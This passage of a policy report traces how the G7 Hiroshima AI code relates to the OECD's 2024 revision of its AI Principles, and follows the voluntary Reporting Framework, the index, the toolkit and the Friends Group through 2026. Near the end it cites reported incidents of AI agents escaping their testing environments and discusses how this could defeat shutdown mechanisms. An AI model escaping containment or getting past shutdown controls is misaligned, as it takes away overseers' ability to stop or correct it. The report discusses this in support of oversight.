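| 1. Identify, test for and reduce risks | Systematic risk management in each phase of the lifecycle (1.5) | Yes |
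| 2. Look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release | Safeguards against intentional and unintentional misuse (1.2) | Partly: foreseeable misuse only |
| 3. Publish capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | Information on systems' "capabilities and limitations" (1.3) | No |
| 4. Share information about risks and incidents | Co-operation with other AI actors, suppliers and users on risks (1.5) | No |
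| 5. Adopt and disclose governance and risk policies | Risk management and responsible business conduct (1.5) | Partly: risk management only |
| 6. Invest in physical security and cybersecurity | Secure systems that pose no unreasonable "safety and/or security risks" (1.4) | Mostly: only safety risks in the last phrase |
| 7. Use watermarks or similar techniques, where technically feasible | Mechanisms for information integrity, "where technically feasible" (1.4) | No |
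| 8. Give priority to research on risks | Investment in research on trustworthy AI and its social implications (2.1) | Yes, for governments |
| 9. Give priority to problems such as climate, health and education | Beneficial outcomes for people and the planet (1.1) | Yes, without "environmental sustainability" |
| 10. Contribute to technical standards | Global technical standards (2.5) | Yes, for governments |
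| 11. Manage data quality and protect personal data and intellectual property | Privacy and intellectual property among the risks (1.5) | Partly: privacy only |

Every action in the Hiroshima code has some counterpart in the OECD principles, but about half of the matches are with text that dates from 2019. Actions 3 and 7 are the most likely to have influenced the revision. Under the Hiroshima guiding principles, as Iida reproduced them, organisations should report their systems' "capabilities, limitations" and proper uses, which is very close to the new wording in principle 1.3. Action 7 shares a qualifying phrase and a general purpose with clause 1.4(c), since watermarks can help people judge where content came from. But these expressions are common in technology policy, and the OECD could have arrived at them without the code.

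The revised principles match action 4 only in part, because they encourage companies to co-operate on risk but do not mention reporting incidents to one another. They also omit the code's most specific material, such as independent testing, watermarks and the protection of model weights. These omissions are weak evidence against the code's influence, because a short statement of principles would not normally include so much detail. The provision on overriding and decommissioning systems is stronger evidence, because it has no express counterpart in the code and the OECD traced it to the British summit.

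### How far Hiroshima shaped the revision

The better evidence for Japan's claim is that the OECD's review reused the G7's survey questions and cited the G7's priorities. The Hiroshima AI Process therefore contributed to the revision.

The survey may also have made the two groups' concerns look more alike than they were. The OECD noted below its charts that governments picked five risks from a preset list. If that list, like the questions, came from the G7 questionnaire, governments could mainly rank concerns already listed in the G7 exercise.

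The OECD Principles also influenced the Hiroshima process. Jerry Sheehan, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, told Japan SPOTLIGHT on 28 March 2024, during the revision, that Japan had given "a good push" when the OECD began its work on AI in 2016. But he said the OECD Principles had been "very influential" in moving the G7's Hiroshima process forward. Sheehan was speaking to a Japanese magazine and had no evident reason to play down Japan's part. The OECD had also supported the G7 throughout 2023 and analysed the G7's answers using its own Principles, so some of the alignment came from the same organisation working on both texts.

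The Recommendation never mentions Hiroshima, but this proves little, because its preamble refers to work on AI in other forums without naming any of them. The OECD (2024) also did not mention Hiroshima when it announced the revision, which is more telling. It attributed the changes to general-purpose and generative AI, and listed the provision on overriding and decommissioning first. The 2024 Report to Council does describe the Hiroshima AI Process, but as one of many international efforts, along with the British summit, a United Nations advisory body and the EU-US Trade and Technology Council.

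Iida may have been the most direct link. His June 2024 slides list him as chair of both the OECD's digital committee and the G7's Hiroshima working group. *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework* (Teramura and Iida, 2025) shows him still chairing the OECD committee a year later, and also chairing the Friends Group. If he already chaired the committee when it prepared the draft, one Japanese official was guiding both processes at once. However, the slides do not give the date he took the post, and a committee chair also needs the members' agreement. Iida worked for the ministry that claimed the alignment, so his remark about synergy is not independent support for that claim.

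No negotiator or scholar appears to have published an account, in English or Japanese, that settles how far the Hiroshima process shaped the revision. On the available evidence, the claim of "alignment" is fair if it means that the OECD took account of the G7's work and produced a compatible text. The Hiroshima process probably strengthened the case for the wording on disinformation, and may have helped with transparency and intellectual property. There is no good evidence that it determined the revision as a whole, or that Japan changed the Principles by chairing the meeting. The committee's successive drafts from December 2023 to April 2024, and the members' comments on them, would be the best sources for a firmer answer.

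## Putting the Principles and the Hiroshima code into practice, 2024 to 2026

Ministers meeting in Paris had asked the OECD to help put the revised Principles into practice. The OECD built the Reporting Framework, a questionnaire for companies about how they apply the Hiroshima code of conduct. It later added an index of progress and a policy toolkit for governments. Meanwhile, Japan continued to enlarge the Friends Group.

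### How the Reporting Framework works

According to CAIDP, G7 ministers meeting at Trento in March 2024 tasked the OECD with developing tools to monitor the code, and 20 organisations from 10 countries tested a first version that summer. The G7 finalised the monitoring framework in December, according to *News & Updates* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and the OECD launched it in February 2025.

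Participation is voluntary. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, describe a first version with 39 questions. (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process.) It was open to organisations that develop or deploy advanced AI and have their base in an OECD country, a GPAI member or an Adherent. The questions fall under seven themes, which together cover the code's 11 actions:

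1. identifying and evaluating risks;
2. managing risks and keeping information secure;
3. publishing information about advanced AI systems, such as their capabilities and limitations;
4. governing the organisation and handling incidents;
5. helping people recognise AI-generated content and trace its origin;
6. research and investment in AI safety;
7. using AI to advance human and global interests.

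Organisations must answer every question, attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, and report again at least every 12 months. The OECD publishes the reports in full. According to its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, that no answer is missing and that the links work, but they do not assess the substance of the answers.

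Organisations that commit to the code and complete the questionnaire appear on a public list called the HAIP Brand. A listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. The OECD may remove an organisation whose actions contradict its answers, but nobody at the OECD checks those answers, so a journalist or a former employee would probably have to find the discrepancy first.

Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026 at an event alongside the G7 digital ministers' meeting in Paris. The OECD designed it mainly to bring in smaller companies (OECD, 2026). It separates model developers, application developers and deployers, so a hospital that buys a chatbot can focus on how it uses the product. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with written explanations, and some deal with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with limited human direction.

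### Who reports

Twenty-five organisations reported in 2025 and 31 between June and September 2026, according to *Inside AI risk management*, an OECD staff blog post of 23 November 2026. The OECD's public register shows four more reports in November.

About half of the 31 were newcomers. Nine of the organisations from 2025, including Amazon, SoftBank and the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks, had not reported again by the end of November 2026, more than a year after their 2025 reports. More than 50 organisations had pledged in May to use the new version, but fewer than half had done so by then. The rest still had time to be included in the OECD's next analytical report, which will use submissions received by 15 January 2027.

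Judging by the register, host governments also seem to influence which organisations file reports. Japanese organisations filed nine of the 25 reports in 2025, and French ones filed none. In 2026, with France chairing the G7, French organisations filed nine of the first 31 reports.

Among the best-known model developers, the record is as follows:

| Developer | Reported in 2025 | Reported under version 2.0 by the end of November 2026 |
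|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Probably |
| Amazon | Yes | No, but pledged to |
| Cohere (Canada) | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI (France) | No | No, but pledged to |
| Meta | No | No |
| xAI | No | No |

No Chinese developer has reported. China belongs to neither the OECD nor GPAI and has not signed up to the Principles, so companies based there are not eligible to report. Meta and xAI are American companies and could report if they chose to.

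### What the reports contain

The OECD published its analysis of the first round, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, in September 2025. It drew on the first 20 submissions and, according to Bogen and colleagues, described companies' practices under each of the seven themes. It did not examine organisations that had not taken part. Bogen and colleagues later reviewed 24 submissions, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some people who had designed or used the framework.

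The organisations' reports on the Hiroshima code were hard to compare. Thirteen covered company-wide practices, ten also covered specific models, and one focused on models. They ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Among the large developers, Anthropic's report had 10 pages, Google's 28, OpenAI's 30 and Microsoft's 60, according to Brookings' *HAIP Report Annex* (2026). Length is a poor guide to openness because a third of the organisations relied heavily on links to other documents. Some of the companies under the closest public scrutiny gave less detail in their reports and referred readers to policies they had already published.

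Telecommunications and IT companies tended to treat AI as part of their ordinary risk management. They described ethics committees, security rules and legal reviews at length but said little about the risks of the most advanced models. This is understandable for companies that mostly use models built by others, but it makes the number of reports a poor measure of how widely developers apply the code's more demanding actions.

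The second round has produced clearer figures, at least on agents. In the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, a blog post of 1 December 2026, two staff members counted 26 organisations among the 31 that build or deploy agents. Of these:

- 20 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents;
- 16 described how they deal with agents when managing risk over a system's lifecycle;
- 8 assessed the whole system, including the tools, data and memory available to the model and the other systems connected to it.

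The last figure is the most worrying. A model that performs safely in a conversation can still do damage once it has access to a company's payment system, and a test of the model alone would not reveal this. Small organisations can assess whole systems too, since one of the eight was a business with fewer than ten employees, which examined what each tool "could do without human action". But the figures only cover what organisations chose to report. Some of the other 18 may assess whole systems without reporting it, and organisations that volunteer to report are probably more careful than average.

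### Criticism of voluntary reporting

Bogen and colleagues supported the framework but found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Many organisations did not separate what they already did from what they planned. Organisations described red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, but rarely gave error rates or other results. The answers lacked detail partly because many questions asked whether an organisation did something but not how. A company could therefore mention its privacy policy without explaining how it kept personal details out of training data.

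The study recommended more structured questions, separate guidance for developers and deployers, quantitative measures, and a statement of which parts of a report an outside auditor had checked. It is not a hostile source, since Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings and one author had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the study appeared. Brookings states that no donation influenced the findings.

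Version 2.0 largely meets the first two recommendations, with its tick-boxes and separate roles. The study may not have caused these changes, since G7 ministers had asked the OECD a month earlier to make the reports easier to understand, and companies had told the OECD that they were unsure what to write about.

The OECD still does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" reports before publication, according to a notice on its register, and organisations alone are responsible for their accuracy. The OECD argues that publication builds trust and lets organisations learn from each other. This argument has some merit, since a small company can copy a good procedure from Microsoft's report even if nobody has audited it. Stricter rules might also drive companies away. University of Tokyo researchers who interviewed 11 participants met with objections when they proposed ranking or scoring the reports.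 But a customer or regulator cannot tell from an unchecked report whether a company really follows the code.

In June 2025 CAIDP welcomed the first reports as a step towards accountability, but argued that voluntary commitments could not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights. It urged the G7 to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law.

The European Union already has such a law, the AI Act. *Bridging frameworks*, a guest post published by the OECD in September 2026 and written by two people from the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), reports that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 concern matters covered by the Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Of those questions, 58% align strongly or partly with the EU requirements, which is a little under half of the whole questionnaire. A company that has prepared evidence for the EU can therefore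 reuse much of it in its Hiroshima report, which makes the information public but is not legally required.

### An index and a toolkit for governments

The OECD.AI Index, which the OECD (2026) published on 19 February 2026, measures how far countries implement the Recommendation. It covers only the recommendations to governments, not the principles for AI actors, so it does not score whether companies in a country can shut down their systems or deal with AI-amplified disinformation.

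In its technical paper, the OECD (2026) uses the same method as most composite indices. It starts with 28 indicators for its member countries and puts the data into a consistent form. It then fills gaps with estimates, converts the indicators to a common scale, gives each a weight and combines them. The weights matter a great deal because they determine which country ranks higher when one has powerful computers but few trained specialists and another has the reverse.

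The first results cover 2023 and 2024 and vary widely between countries and between parts of the Index, according to *ОЕСР* (2026), a Ukrainian summary from the National Repository of Academic Texts. The OECD plans to extend the Index to all GPAI members. These results can serve as a baseline, but they show almost nothing about the effect of the 2024 revision, because ministers adopted it a third of the way through 2024. The Index also measures national AI capabilities as well as policy, so a rich country with a large AI industry may score well on some indicators regardless of its government's view of the Principles.

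The OECD's AI Policy Toolkit, launched in June 2026, responds more directly to the Adherents who had found the Principles too general. Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments* describes it as an online resource that helps governments choose priorities and find examples from other countries. Japan and the United Kingdom supported the OECD's related work in Southeast Asia, including workshops in Bangkok. Officials there wanted to know which measures to take first and how to co-ordinate their ministries. The OECD's *From dialogue to delivery* concludes that the challenge "is no longer defining principles but making them work in practice".

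### The Friends Group and later G7 presidencies

The Friends Group grew from 49 countries and regions at its launch to 58 in October 2025, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025). By March 2026 it had 66. It had no African members at first but now includes Kenya and Nigeria. By comparison, the Principles had 47 Adherents in early 2024, including the European Union. A separate Partners' Community of companies and international organisations began with 16 members in February 2025 and had 38 a year later.

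Japan has held two meetings of the group in Tokyo, in February 2025 and March 2026. Thirty-four members, about half of the total, attended the second, and nine sent ministers, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The meeting opened with a message from Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, who had proposed international AI guidelines at Takamatsu ten years earlier.

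The meeting produced an action plan of voluntary projects with no common targets (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). Some of the projects were new. Singapore and Japan were to compare the Hiroshima code with guidance from the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN, and SaferAI, a European non-profit, planned a workshop on modelling large-scale risks from the most advanced AI. The World Bank and Japan would run courses for member governments. Much of the rest was work companies were doing anyway, such as Salesforce's free online courses and Autodesk's information cards about its AI features.

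In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues counted 13 Friends Group countries whose organisations could not use the Reporting Framework to report publicly on how they applied the code, even though Japan had persuaded their governments to support it. The 13 included Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. Three others are EU members and may qualify through the EU.

Each later G7 presidency has kept the Hiroshima AI Process going. Italy's presidency produced the framework, and Gulf Today's *G7 agrees to launch action plan over AI impact on labour* (2024) reported that G7 leaders welcomed support from outside the group at their June 2024 summit. Canada gave the process a smaller role in 2025. The leaders' main AI initiative that year was a roadmap for getting businesses to adopt AI, in which they cited the Hiroshima process as a way to "foster trust", according to CAIDP. France hosted the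 launch of version 2.0 in 2026. The OECD presented the new version again on 2 June at a side event of its ministerial meeting, two years after Kishida launched the Friends Group at the 2024 meeting.

### Whether the 2024 wording has held

The text of the Principles appears unchanged since 2024. The Ukrainian summary of February 2026 dates the latest revision to 2024, and the OECD uses the 2024 wording on "interoperable governance" in the list of recommendations that its Index measures.

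Political support for the Principles' clause on misinformation and disinformation has weakened since the United States accepted it in 2024. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the country's standards agency to remove references to misinformation from its guidance on managing AI risk. In a passage that named the OECD and the G7 among other bodies, the administration also complained that too many international efforts on AI had promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct. It still treated some false content as a problem, and recommended work on detecting deepfakes offered as evidence in court.

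The United States remains an Adherent to the Recommendation. It was also still in the G7 when the group endorsed the Hiroshima process in 2025, and American companies continued to report. But its government no longer wants its own risk guidance to cover misinformation, so the clause has lost much of its practical force in the largest AI power among the Adherents. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report*, three other Adherents, Japan, South Korea and Italy, passed national AI laws in 2025 while the United States shifted towards deregulation.

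The clause on overriding and shutting down systems has become more relevant. The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a guest post of 4 December 2026, begins with recent incidents in which agents from several leading developers escaped their testing environments. It argues that governments often cannot estimate how likely or severe an AI risk is, so they should also reduce vulnerabilities, limit the spread of harm and keep the ability to adapt.

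The argument is about policy in general, but it supports clause 1.4(b) well, because a company can install a way to stop an agent without knowing how likely it is to need one. The incidents also show that a shutdown mechanism may fail if it depends on the test environment, since an agent that has left that environment has already got past one safeguard. CAIDP has asked the G7 for something stricter, an obligation to terminate AI systems that evade human control. The OECD's clause calls for the means to shut a system down and leaves the decision to use them to others.

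The OECD committee's next report to the Council on the Principles is due by May 2029.
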